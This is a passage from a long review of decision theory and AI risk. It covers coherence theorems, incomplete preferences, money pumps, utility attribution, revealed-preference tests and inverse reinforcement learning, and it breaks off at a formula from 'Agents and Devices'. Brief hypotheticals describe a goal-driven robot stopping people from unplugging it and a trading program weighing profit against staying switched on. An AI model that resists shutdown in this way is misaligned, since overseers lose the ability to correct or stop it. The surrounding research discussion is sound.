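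The complete class theorem, which links avoiding dominated options to maximising expected utility, comes closest to showing that a capable system must behave as if it maximised a utility function. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether it will rain. Route P is worth 4 in rain and 0 in sunshine, route Q is worth 0 in rain and 4 in sunshine, and route R is worth 1 in either. Tossing a coin between P and Q has an expected value of 2 whatever the weather, so it dominates R. As the theorem requires, R also fails to maximise expected utility for every probability of rain. If that probability is p, the expected values of P and Q are 4p and 4(1 − p), and at least one of these is 2 or more, while R is worth only 1. But the example assumes that outcomes can be valued on a single scale. The theorem would not apply to a robot that couldn't compare a quick delivery with a dry parcel, and so couldn't assign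 these values.

Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities alone. Thornley finds two gaps in the derivation. Omohundro ignores completeness, so he treats the absence of cycles as if it were transitivity, and he also ignores continuity.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any state of the world to any other, with a negative price meaning that it wants payment, and that nobody can profit by leading it round a cycle. If it would pay two euros to move from state 1 to state 2, and one euro to move from 2 to 3, then it must demand payment to return from 3 to 1. Otherwise it would lose at least three euros on every lap. The theorem does derive a fact about preferences from the absence of money pumps, but it excludes only cycles. As Shah himself points out, an agent with a price for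 every move already has complete preferences.

Shah and Thornley turned out to agree about the mathematics. Shah still thought that Thornley was using an odd definition of "coherence theorem", and that an English summary of a theorem need not list every assumption. Another critic compared Thornley's argument to denying that voting impossibility theorems exist because the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem can fail. These are reasonable complaints about the label, but the premise still lacks a proof, so the more important question is whether anything would push an AI system towards complete preferences.

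### Preferences with gaps

An agent with no strict preference between two options may be indifferent, or it may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, in which it ranks neither option at least as high as the other. Completeness rules out preferential gaps. We can tell the two apart by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer one of them if it gains an extra dollar. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar comes with the egg, which shows that they have a preferential gap.

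An agent has a gap in its preferences when it neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Gaps can show up in behaviour even if the agent always has to choose something. Suppose an agent picks A over B and then swaps A for B. If it always acts on its strict preferences, it has no strict preference between A and B. Suppose it is then offered A plus a dollar in exchange for B. An indifferent agent would accept, so if this one refuses, it has a gap. The test depends on knowing that the agent likes dollars. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because without one every choice is compatible with every theory of what the agent prefers.

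The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997 how a gap in an agent's preferences might leave it worse off. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but can't rank B against either. Suppose it starts with A and someone offers to trade B for it. Since the agent doesn't prefer A to B, it may accept. Someone then offers A-minus for B, and since the agent doesn't prefer B to A-minus, it may accept again. It now has the egg without the dollar, although it could have kept both.

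However, the agent's preferences don't force it to make these trades. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it ranks strictly below one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A for B will then refuse A-minus. This rule lets the agent keep its gaps while blocking every money pump that exploits them.

Thornley also argues that an agent following this rule will never have to act against its preferences, as long as it knows which offers are coming, can reason backwards from the last of them, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose it turned down A and now has a choice between P and Q. The rule forbids P because P is worse than A. This would be a problem only if the agent preferred P to Q. But then, by transitivity, Q would also be worse than A, and an agent that had foreseen this would not have turned down A. An agent that didn't foresee it could end up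 with no permitted choice, but Thornley would blame that on its lack of information.

### Replies to Thornley

Gustafsson responded that Thornley's rule is a version of resolute choice, the policy of sticking to a plan even if one would not choose it afresh. He had already criticised that policy in his book. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. On his view, an agent choosing between B and A-minus has no reason to refuse A-minus, because A is no longer available and the agent doesn't prefer B to A-minus. He also notes that an agent can avoid the loss by having complete preferences, so the danger of being money-pumped is no special reason to adopt Thornley's rule.

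Thornley accepts, for the sake of argument, that the agent has no reason at that moment to refuse A-minus. But Gustafsson's claim is about what rationality requires, and predictions about AI need a claim about what advanced systems will do. To rule out Thornley's agent, one would have to show that no advanced system will let its choices depend on options it passed up earlier, and that seems hard. A training process that penalised losses would penalise an agent that ended up with A-minus, but nothing in that penalty would favour an agent that had filled the gaps in its preferences over one that remembered what it had turned down.

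The dispute over completeness affects the other axioms too, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume it. An agent with cyclic strict preferences can still be money-pumped without that assumption, as Shah's example illustrates. But the transitivity axiom covers more than such cycles, since it also applies to rankings of "at least as high as".

Another reply was that if an agent can't compare two goods, it shouldn't object to swapping them, so a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps to complete a money pump. This would defeat an agent that accepted every trade it didn't consider worse, but Thornley's agent would refuse the last swap.

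One critic asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. Other readers answered that an agent might need to think for a hundred times as long to settle every comparison properly, and that settling them arbitrarily might create cycles and make the agent easier to exploit than before. This is a plausible reason for a system with limited computing power to leave rare comparisons open, but a weaker one for comparisons that come up every day.

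### Do the gaps close over time?

Once Thornley's agent has turned down A for B, it will always choose B over A-minus, as it would if it preferred B. Thornley accepts that the agent may eventually behave as though its preferences were complete, but only after turning down a wide enough range of options, which could take a very long time or never happen.

The resemblance also depends on the agent's history. Suppose one copy of the agent gave up A for B yesterday, while another copy received B as a gift and has never been offered A. Today both can swap B for A-minus. The first copy will refuse, but the second may accept. No utility function that assigns one fixed number to B and another to A-minus can explain this difference. We would have to include past offers in the description of each outcome, and then a utility function fitted to one copy would be little help in predicting the other.

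John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, models incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents. Each member has its own utility function and can veto any trade. Suppose there are two members, and A-plus is a slightly better version of A:

| Option | Utility for member 1 | Utility for member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A-plus | 4 | 2 |
| A | 3 | 1 |
| A-minus | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 |

Both members rank A-plus above A and A above A-minus, but they disagree about B, so the committee's preferences have gaps. It trades only for things it strictly prefers to what it has. If it holds A, member 1 vetoes B, so nobody can lead the committee through B to A-minus. A market resembles such a committee because each trader can refuse a deal that would make them worse off. The market as a whole need not have a utility function. Wentworth and Yudkowsky have debated these ideas in public. *A stylized dialogue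 on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, based partly on that debate, opens with Wentworth's complaint that alignment researchers don't understand the most basic theory of agents.

The committee's caution can keep it from reaching an outcome that both members prefer. Suppose it could trade A for B and then B for A-plus, which would be better than A for both members. Member 1 blocks the first trade, so they stay with A. They could agree in advance to make both trades, but the agreement would have to be binding, because member 2 would want to keep B once they held it.

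Bargains of this kind could turn a committee into something like a single maximiser. Suppose a coin toss will decide which trade the committee is offered. After heads, member 1 would gain three units of utility from the trade and member 2 would lose one. After tails, member 2 would gain three and member 1 would lose one. If each member keeps its veto, the committee refuses both trades. If the members agree before the toss to accept either trade, each expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 unit. A committee that made every bargain of this sort would maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

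One advantage of the coin-toss argument over the usual money pumps is that it doesn't need an exploiter. An agent with gaps in its preferences can miss out on what it would itself recognise as gains, even if everyone it meets is honest. But the committee has to foresee its opportunities, agree on how much weight each member gets, and keep to the agreement after the coin has landed. Nothing guarantees that a trained network with such gaps will do any of this. Even if it does, different bargains would give the members different weights, so we could not work out the final utility function from the original preferences.

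### Will AI systems avoid exploitation?

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines the wider argument. Riley Harris's summary of the paper divides the argument into three claims: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what expected utility maximisers will do. Bales thinks all three are false, but that the way the argument fails can teach us something about how to model advanced AI.

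A very capable system might still leave itself open to exploitation, because avoiding it takes resources and is only worthwhile if someone is in a position to exploit the system. Suppose a system makes a million decisions, and one of them exposes a cycle in its preferences that costs it €3. If checking each decision for consistency costs a hundredth of a cent, the checks cost €100 in total, so the system does better by accepting the loss. Checking becomes worthwhile if a competitor discovers the cycle and repeats it ten thousand times, for a loss of €30,000. Several readers of Thornley's post doubted that anyone would be in a position to do this to a superintelligent AI. Financial markets push traders to price things consistently, but it isn't obvious that a system which learned consistency there would extend it to everything else it cares about. Removing a cycle also means giving up at least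 one of the preferences that formed it, which the system may count as a loss.

Thornley's agent is a counterexample, at least for gaps, to the claim that avoiding exploitation requires maximising expected utility. Even if an AI system did maximise expected utility, we could not predict its behaviour without knowing its utility function. A robot that maximises deliveries and one that minimises them can both satisfy all four axioms while behaving in opposite ways. Shah argues that coherence alone doesn't even imply goal-directed behaviour, while Grace (2021) defends a connection between the two in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

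### Which violations are costly?

How much an agent loses by violating an axiom depends on the axiom, how the agent makes decisions, and what other people offer it.

| Violation | An agent that loses by it | A way to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle of strict preferences | One that accepts each improvement as it comes | Look ahead to the last offer, which defeats simple pumps |
| Gap | One that accepts any trade it doesn't consider worse and forgets what it turned down | Never take something worse than an option already refused |
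| Breach of independence | One that decides afresh after each chance event without looking ahead | Foresee the later choice, or keep to the original plan |
| Breach of continuity | Hard to find in ordinary trade | Usually none needed |

Cyclic preferences are the kind of incoherence most likely to do harm without an adversary. A robot with cyclic preferences over a dock's three bays would run down its battery moving between them if they happened to become free in the wrong order. Training that rewards quick deliveries would tend to remove this fault, because the extra trips lower the reward.

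Violating continuity may do an agent no harm. A robot that puts an intact parcel before everything else can rank lotteries by their risk of breakage and break ties by the chance of reaching the dock. Its ranking is complete, transitive and consistent with independence, but representing it takes two numbers per lottery, and expected utility allows only one. Gustafsson offers a money pump against agents that violate continuity, but an engineer watching this robot at work would probably not notice it losing anything.

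Pressure towards coherence comes from the choices a system actually faces in its environment. It is strongest when similar choices recur, mistakes worsen results that the training process measures, and competitors can look for weaknesses. A trading program that has survived for years under such conditions probably has few exploitable cycles in its preferences among shares. Its record is much weaker evidence of how it would choose between making a profit and staying switched on, because it has never had to make that choice.

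## If some utility function fits any behaviour, what does attributing one add?

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) argues that we cannot predict what a capable AI system will do just from knowing that it maximises some utility function, because we can write a utility function to fit any behaviour. His critics mostly accept the mathematics, but reply that a utility function has to meet some further condition before it is worth attributing. They disagree about what that condition is.

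### A perfect maximiser that only twitches

Shah's construction starts from a system's policy. Let a history be everything that has happened so far, including the system's own actions. For every history h and every action a, define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The system scores 1 at every step. No other policy can score more than that, so the system is a perfect maximiser of U.

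This version needs a small repair, as a co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out. Suppose a robot does nothing but twitch, and twitching wears out its motor after three steps. If it rested for the first step, the motor would last ten steps in total. Twitching throughout scores 3, but resting once and then twitching nine times scores 9, so the robot's actual behaviour doesn't maximise U. We can fix this by giving 0 for every step after the first departure from the policy. Equivalently, we can give utility 1 to any complete history in which the system always follows its policy, and 0 to every other history.

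Shah gives two more examples: an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter "A", and an agent whose action for each history was chosen at random in advance. All three agents maximise expected utility, and there is no particular way to exploit any of them, yet none seems to have a goal. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't exclude them. Most of those axioms concern gambles, so in a world without chance they require little more than transitive preferences. If each outcome is an entire history, we only ever see the system bring about one outcome, and we can always rank that one first in a transitive ordering.

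Since some utility function fits any behaviour, maximising one doesn't by itself make a system dangerous. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might be dangerous, since it could hoard spare motors and stop people from unplugging it. A random number generator wired to some motors will do neither, but if it breaks down at noon, we can still say it was maximising a utility function that gives 1 to breaking down at noon. One reader called this the "Texas sharpshooter" utility function, after the man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

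The construction also shows that a slightly wrong utility function need not lead to catastrophe, as is commonly feared. If a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and wrongly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe, the error results only in a stubbed toe. The worry makes sense for functions that are wrong about some broad concept, but these are a very special group, and a system that maximises one of them already has a goal.

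Shah thinks that assuming intelligence doesn't rule out the twitching robot, because part of the robot might predict the world very accurately without affecting what the robot does. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but this is a fact about the people who build AI systems, and no coherence theorem includes it.

### Utility over states of the world

The construction depends on letting utility vary with the whole history, so an obvious reply is to forbid this. Richard Ngo examines this reply in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), using the example of an agent that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If utility depends only on the state of the world at the end, and the agent values money, then no utility function fits this trip, because the agent could have stayed in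 San Francisco and kept the $150. If utility can depend on the history, the agent may value the round trip itself.

So the restriction gives the attribution some content, but it also excludes some reasonable goals. Suppose you want to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to show whether you succeeded, since the records of earlier readers might be lost or forged. Shah suggested to Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song in full. Playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest would not satisfy them. Anyone who cares about keeping promises, and not only about the results, also has such preferences.

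There is a further difficulty, which is that nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller comes back to San Francisco slightly older, perhaps sunburnt, and with new memories. Strictly speaking, it paid $150 to move from one state to a different one, and some utility function over states fits that perfectly well. We normally ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call this inconsistent, even though they now remember having refused. But no coherence theorem forbids an agent from caring enormously about that memory, or about the pattern of static on a television. Ngo concludes that we should give up formal coherence as a predictor of real behaviour and use the admittedly subjective idea of goal-directedness. (He later added that he was no longer confident that his definitions of coherence were useful, though he stood by the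 broad thrust.)

This seems to be a weaker objection to attributing utility functions than Ngo suggests. Somebody has to decide which differences between states matter, but that decision can be good or bad. An engineer who claims that a warehouse robot cares where the parcels end up, but not what is on the break room television, has made a prediction that could be false.

### What the system would have done

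Another reply is to look at more behaviour. We see only one history when we watch the traveller, but we can often find out what software would do in many situations. We can save the warehouse robot's program, restore a copy for each test, and make each copy a different offer. Suppose one copy chooses the dock over the shelf, another the shelf over the floor, and a third the floor over the dock. All three started with identical memories, so sunburn and ageing can't explain the cycle, and no ranking of the three places fits their choices.

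When a critic raised this point in discussion, Shah conceded that expected utility maximisation is not vacuous if we have such counterfactual behaviour. He also accepted that it is often easy to say what counts as a limited resource for a particular system, and that coherence theorems then have content. The critic's example was the bacterium *E. coli*, which has to find food without wasting energy, so the theorems should imply something about how it swims that experiments could disprove. Shah thought he might have to change his title, perhaps to say that coherence arguments do not imply AI risk, but that his essay would be effectively the same. He was arguing against people who start only from the premise that a system is intelligent, and they have no counterfactual behaviour to examine.

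Shah arguably conceded more than he had to. His function U is defined for every history, so it fits the three copies as well. We only have to treat "the dock, when the alternative was the shelf" and "the dock, when the alternative was the floor" as different outcomes, which philosophers call fine individuation. This always works, but the number of outcomes grows quickly, from 6 for three places to 9,900 for a hundred. A utility function with a separate entry for each of those 9,900 outcomes looks much more like a record of the robot's choices than an explanation of them.

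### Is the utility function shorter than the behaviour?

This suggests judging a utility function by its length. In a 2019 reply to Shah, Ronny Fernandez imagines sending someone a program that predicts the twitching robot's behaviour. One program prints "twitch" over and over. Another models the whole world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movement that maximises Shah's utility function. The second program is much longer and predicts no better. Fernandez proposes that a system's behaviour is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models the system as an expected utility maximiser.

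Suppose a robot faces 1,000 situations and has two options in each. A table of its choices takes 1,000 bits, one for each situation. Suppose also that describing a planner and a map of the warehouse takes 250 bits (a real planner would take far more), and that describing the goal of getting parcels to the dock takes 50. Finally, suppose the shortest description of the delivery robot that doesn't mention a goal is a list of separate habits, which takes 700 bits.

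| System | Shortest description without a goal | Shortest description with a goal and a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses by a list of old coin tosses | 1,000 bits | 1,250 bits |
| Always twitches | 10 bits | 260 bits |
| Delivers parcels | 700 bits | 300 bits |

For the coin-toss robot and the twitching robot, the only utility functions that fit are of Shah's kind. Such a function has to contain the whole policy, so it is as long as a description of the behaviour itself, and the explanation needs a planner as well. For the delivery robot, however, attributing a goal shortens the description of its behaviour by 400 bits.

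A 300-bit description is very unlikely to fit 1,000 choices by luck. There are 2^1000 possible tables but fewer than 2^301 descriptions of 300 bits or less, so the chance that any of them fits a table of coin tosses is below 1 in 2^699. *Goals and short descriptions* (2020) uses the same fact, that most lookup tables are incompressible, to argue that short descriptions are a mark of goal-directed policies. The method also works when some predictions are wrong. If the delivery goal predicts only 950 of the choices, we can list the 50 exceptions in about 280 more bits, and the total of 580 is still less than 700.

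A short description is not enough to justify attributing a goal, though. Shah pointed out in response to that post that a policy of always choosing action A has an extremely short description and no apparent goal. We have to compare descriptions that include a goal with descriptions that don't, as in the table.

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematics of AI alignment, builds the comparison into a definition. On her account, a system has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some utility function and some starting beliefs for which every policy that does at least as well satisfies:

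length of policy ≥ length of utility function + length of beliefs + g

The system's own policy is among those that do at least as well as the system, so it must meet this condition too. Shah's utility function is about as long as the policy, so g is zero or less. In a review of Shah's essay, Kosoy agrees that the theorems don't imply goal-directed behaviour. But she reads Yudkowsky as making a different claim, that if an agent is goal-directed, then expected utility is the right way to model it. She takes the fact that some utility function fits any behaviour as a sign that the von Neumann–Morgenstern assumptions are too weak for studying goals and that researchers should look for better ones.

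Orseau and colleagues took a related approach in 2018. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), they gave simpler utility functions a higher initial probability, then calculated from a system's behaviour how likely it was to be an agent rather than "just a device".

The simplicity criterion has some problems. No general method can find the shortest program that predicts a system, so in practice we compare the descriptions we have thought of. Somebody also has to decide which programs count as containing a planner. The result depends on the amount of data, since a planner that takes 10,000 bits cannot shorten the description of 1,000 binary choices but could easily shorten the description of a million. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, although Fernandez notes that changing the language shifts the lengths by at most a fixed amount.

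Fernandez also considers a looser test, whether modelling the system as a maximiser is the best option for a particular observer. Shah objects that this is too broad, since many of his relatives understand their laptops best as pursuing goals but needn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. A reader replied that a mouse also has goals without being dangerous, and that the danger depends on how powerful an optimiser the best model describes. This answers the point about danger, but the test still attributes goals to a laptop just because the observer doesn't know how it works. The shortest-program version avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

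The criterion explains why attributing a goal can be useful. The coin-toss table has no entry for situation 1,001, while a goal combined with a planner yields a prediction about it. That prediction may still be wrong. Two goals, such as "wants to be at the dock" and "wants to be under the lamp", may also be equally short, in which case their length gives no reason to prefer either.

### A pressure, or an implication?

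Grace thinks Shah's argument misses how coherence would affect real systems. Every behaviour is possible for a maximiser, but some behaviours may be much more likely than others. She describes three ways incoherence could lead to change: an agent may revise its own conflicting preferences, designers or a selection process may favour coherent systems, and coherent systems may outcompete incoherent ones.

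These pressures act on what is inside the system, so they can still change a system whose behaviour looks coherent from outside. Grace calls the twitching creature Alex. If Alex twitches because its urges conflict, and it can notice and correct this, it will eventually behave differently, even though Shah's utility function fitted its twitching all along. She compares two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple are enjoying themselves, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. We expect the second couple to drive off sooner or later.

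In a more realistic example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for evening-only access. The user now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. Some utility function fits this sequence, perhaps one that assigns utility to agreeing to things. But if the program really prefers better memberships and saving money, and weighs the two inconsistently, it has a reason to change.

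Grace expects such changes to leave a system's preferences close to what they were. If it sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen, it will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to start wanting something unrelated. She says that nobody knows how strong these pressures are. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still violate the axioms, and the arguments may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences.

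Ngo objects that Grace never explains what it means for a real system to be a coherent maximiser. If we define preferences by behaviour, Shah's construction applies again. If preferences are something internal, we need an account of what that is. The closest Grace comes is a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which is also behaviour. Ngo compares utility to the health points of video game characters. We could prove theorems about health points, and they clearly have something to do with health, but trying to maximise them would not help a doctor much in designing an artificial liver.

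Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, replied that a theorem showing that doctors should use something like health points to decide whom to treat first would be a great advance for medicine. Ngo accepted that such a number might help doctors set priorities, but not understand livers. By the same reasoning, a utility function might summarise well what a system will choose but be a poor guide to how the system works or how to build it.

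In his response to Grace, Shah agrees that coherence arguments may explain how a system with weak or conflicting goals comes to pursue them more strongly. But he doubts the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals. For instance, he questioned whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

Yudkowsky, commenting on Shah's essay, replies that training supplies the missing step. He argues that almost any training environment that grades later outcomes will penalise running in circles, and so will remove strange preferences for histories that contain circles. Another commenter calls this a good argument but says it needs the premise that the system cares about outcomes. He imagines a classroom stock market whose pupils don't care about their pretend money and only want the prices to show funny numbers, which would leave many easy profits that nobody takes. A third commenter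 thinks those pupils would soon run out of money and leave the trading to others.

Whether training removes preferences over histories surely depends on what the training grades. If engineers reward a robot only for getting parcels to the dock, it gains nothing by preferring one route to another. If they also deduct points for driving through the staff canteen, two runs that end in the same state can get different scores, and training favours a robot whose choices depend on the route as well as the destination.

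### How economists test for a utility function

Economists have had a usable version of this claim since 1967, when Sydney Afriat worked out which shopping records fit a utility function. Suppose we know the prices a buyer faced on several occasions and the basket they chose each time. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) calls one basket directly revealed preferred to another if the buyer chose it when they could have afforded the other. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if a chain of such choices leads from basket X to basket Y, the buyer never chooses Y when X would have cost strictly less.

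Two purchases are enough to violate it:

| Prices | Cost of 2 apples and 4 loaves | Cost of 4 apples and 2 loaves | Basket bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: apples €1, loaves €2 | €10 | €8 | 2 apples and 4 loaves |
| Tuesday: apples €2, loaves €1 | €8 | €10 | 4 apples and 2 loaves |

On Monday, the buyer could have bought Tuesday's basket and spent the remaining €2 on more food. If more food is better, Monday's basket must have the higher utility. On Tuesday, the buyer could have bought Monday's basket with €2 left over, so Tuesday's must have the higher utility. No utility function satisfies both conditions.

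Afriat's theorem states that a record fits a continuous and strictly increasing utility function exactly when it satisfies GARP. One way to check this is to look for a utility u for each basket and a positive number λ for each occasion, which represents the value of an extra euro. For every pair of occasions s and t, they must satisfy:

u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s at t's prices − amount spent at t)

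For the table above, this gives u(Tuesday) ≤ u(Monday) − 2λ(Monday) and u(Monday) ≤ u(Tuesday) − 2λ(Tuesday). Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2λ(Monday) − 2λ(Tuesday), which is impossible when both λs are positive. A computer can check these inequalities quickly even for long records.

We can also measure how badly a buyer fails. The critical cost efficiency index, explained in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), is based on how far we must adjust the budgets to remove every violation. Here the index is 0.8, because each rejected basket cost 80% of what the buyer spent. Andrews (*Revealed Rationality*, 2026) points out a flaw in the index. Suppose both goods had cost €1 on Monday, so that the two baskets cost €6 each. The buyer would still violate GARP, because on Monday they chose one basket when they could have had the other for the same price, and on Tuesday they chose the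 other even though the first was cheaper. But the slightest cut to Monday's budget removes the comparison, so the index is 1, the score for perfect consistency. Andrews describes other indices that avoid this problem and measure how much money an adversary could in principle extract. He also suggests testing language models this way by giving them a role, an income and a list of prices.

A buyer can fail Afriat's test because the test restricts the utility function. The function must be the same on every occasion and depend only on the contents of the basket, and more must be better. Without these assumptions, Shah's construction applies again. If "two apples on Monday" and "two apples on Tuesday" are different goods, no pair of purchases can conflict. A buyer who fails the test may still have a consistent goal, such as cooking a different meal each day.

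Passing can mean very little if the test is easy. If prices stay the same and only the buyer's income changes, a buyer who spends everything can't violate GARP, whatever they buy. Even with the crossing budgets in the table, a buyer who divided the €10 at random each day would pass eight times out of nine. Passing is informative only with a larger set of crossing budgets.

Passing the test also doesn't identify a unique utility function. The recorded choices determine at most a ranking of the options, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes. Even the ranking can be incomplete. According to *Revealed Price Preference* (2018), if the choices reveal no preference between two baskets, one utility function that fits the record ranks the first basket higher and another ranks the second higher.

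A buyer can pass every test of this kind without wanting anything. Suppose a short script always spends half its income on apples and half on loaves. At any prices and income, its purchases maximise the number of apples times the number of loaves, so it never violates GARP. To find out whether that utility function adds anything to the script's rule, we have to change something other than prices and income. Suppose both goods cost €1, the script has €10, and the shop allows only three apples per customer. A buyer maximising the product would take three apples and seven loaves. The script buys three apples and five loaves, and leaves €2 unspent.

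## Can a system's goal be identified from behaviour, and can goal-directedness be measured?

Economists can infer a utility function that fits a list of purchases. Inverse reinforcement learning similarly takes a system's sequences of actions and infers a reward function that they would maximise. In this literature, "reward" means whatever researchers take the system to be pursuing, so it corresponds to a utility function and not to the numerical reward used in training. Identifying a system's goal is a different problem from measuring how goal-directed the system is, and researchers have developed separate methods for each.

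### Many rewards for one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning has always had the problem that many rewards fit the same policy. In the simplest case, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every policy maximises it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wrote one of the first papers on the method in 2000, therefore looked for the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule for choosing a candidate excludes the zero reward, but it gives us no reason to think that the system has the chosen goal.

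Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit equally well even with unlimited data. They work out what different kinds of data, such as expert demonstrations or comparisons between two courses of action, leave undetermined about the reward, and how much this matters for different uses of the learned reward.

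The warehouse robot's two lanes show why the use matters. If we have only seen the robot choose between outcomes that were certain, we know that it ranks the dock above the shelf and the shelf above breakage, but not how much it values the shelf. We can predict other choices of this kind, but not whether it will take the fast lane or the slow one.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because the scale of a reward function is arbitrary. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer can remove the rest by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments, such as a warehouse with the lamp moved away from the dock. But Arghal and colleagues point out that this guarantee holds only if the agent sees its whole situation, maximises utility perfectly and keeps the same goal in every new environment, and if the observer can design those environments. They think language models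 are unlikely to meet these conditions.

Mistaken beliefs also make goals harder to identify from behaviour. A robot that drives to the dock's old position may have the goal of reaching that position, or it may have the goal of delivering the parcel and a false belief about where the dock is. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Bellot and others that such differences between an agent's beliefs and the world strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals.

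### The robot that hates delivering parcels

To infer a goal from behaviour, we have to assume something about how well the system pursues it. Many methods assume "noisy rationality": the system usually picks good actions, and worse mistakes are less likely. This works if the mistakes are random, but people tend to repeat their mistakes, and a repeated mistake looks like a preference. For example, if a chess player loses their queen to the same trap in twenty games running, someone using such a method may infer that the player wants to lose it.

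Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens if we don't make such an assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which is anything that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, biases and blunders. We observe only the policy, and many combinations of planner and reward produce the same one. Here are three for the warehouse robot:

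| Planner | Reward for delivering a parcel | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the actions with the highest reward | +1 | Delivers the parcel |
| Anti-rational: picks the actions with the lowest reward | −1 | Delivers the parcel |
| Reflex: follows the delivery policy whatever the reward is | 0 | Delivers the parcel |

Further experiments can't separate these explanations, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the complete policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never come up. If the engineers move the dock, the anti-rational robot will follow it just as the rational one does, because it plans perfectly for the outcome it likes least. The reflex already includes the right response to a moved dock.

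Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the last two combinations. They seem contrived, but they are not more complicated, at least if we measure complexity by the length of the shortest program. Turning the rational robot into the anti-rational one takes only two minus signs, one in front of the reward and one in the planner.

We can calculate the policy from any combination of planner and reward, so no combination can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. If we treat that program as a reflex and add a reward of zero, we get a combination that is about as short as any can be.

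This limits what we can learn from the length of a description. In the earlier example, describing the delivery robot took 300 bits with a planner and a goal, and 700 with a list of habits, which was a good reason to prefer the planner and goal. But we could describe the robot just as briefly with the opposite planner and the opposite goal, so we can't tell from simplicity whether its goal is to deliver parcels or to avoid delivering them.

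Armstrong and Mindermann expect the sensible description of a person to be longer than the silly ones. This is plausible, because a sensible description has to record which actions are mistakes, and that information isn't needed to predict the actions. Their result assumes a "reasonable" programming language and doesn't hold for every language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible description is a single character. How to define a reasonable language is an old, unsolved problem.

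All three combinations lead to the same predictions, so we don't need to know which is right if we only want to predict the robot. But the difference matters a great deal if we want to help the robot or give its goal to a more capable system. For example, an assistant that attributed the second combination to the robot would try to keep parcels away from the dock.

Caution can limit the damage but not eliminate it. Suppose an assistant controls a switch, and its user gains 1 from the right setting and loses 1 from the wrong one. If the assistant doesn't know which is right, choosing "on" may leave the user 2 worse off than necessary. Tossing a coin makes the expected shortfall 1 whichever setting is right, and no other policy can guarantee a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general theorem of this kind, that no policy can guarantee a shortfall of less than half the worst possible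 one.

### Which assumptions would help?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, and that we can't derive these assumptions from observation. One such assumption is that the agent is noisily rational, which excludes the anti-rational planner. Other researchers have assumed particular biases, such as short-sightedness, and inferred their strength together with the agent's preferences.

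A more ambitious assumption is that people make the best use of limited thinking power, so that many apparent biases are sensible shortcuts. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult to apply, and that it relies on human goals being roughly the same as evolution's. They are more hopeful about using people's judgements of one another. We often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally, so we must share some normative assumptions.

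We also know that training shaped an AI system's behaviour. If we assume that training makes a system better at getting whatever it pursues, we can rule out the explanation that a robot has become better at getting what it hates. The assumption seems reasonable, but it doesn't rule out the reflex, because training can produce a system that pursues nothing.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a way of calculating the probability that a system is pursuing a goal at all. They compare two families of explanations. A device is a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs, while an agent is a utility function combined with the assumption that the system usually acts to maximise it. They start by giving each family a probability of 1/2, then apply Bayes' rule:

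P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

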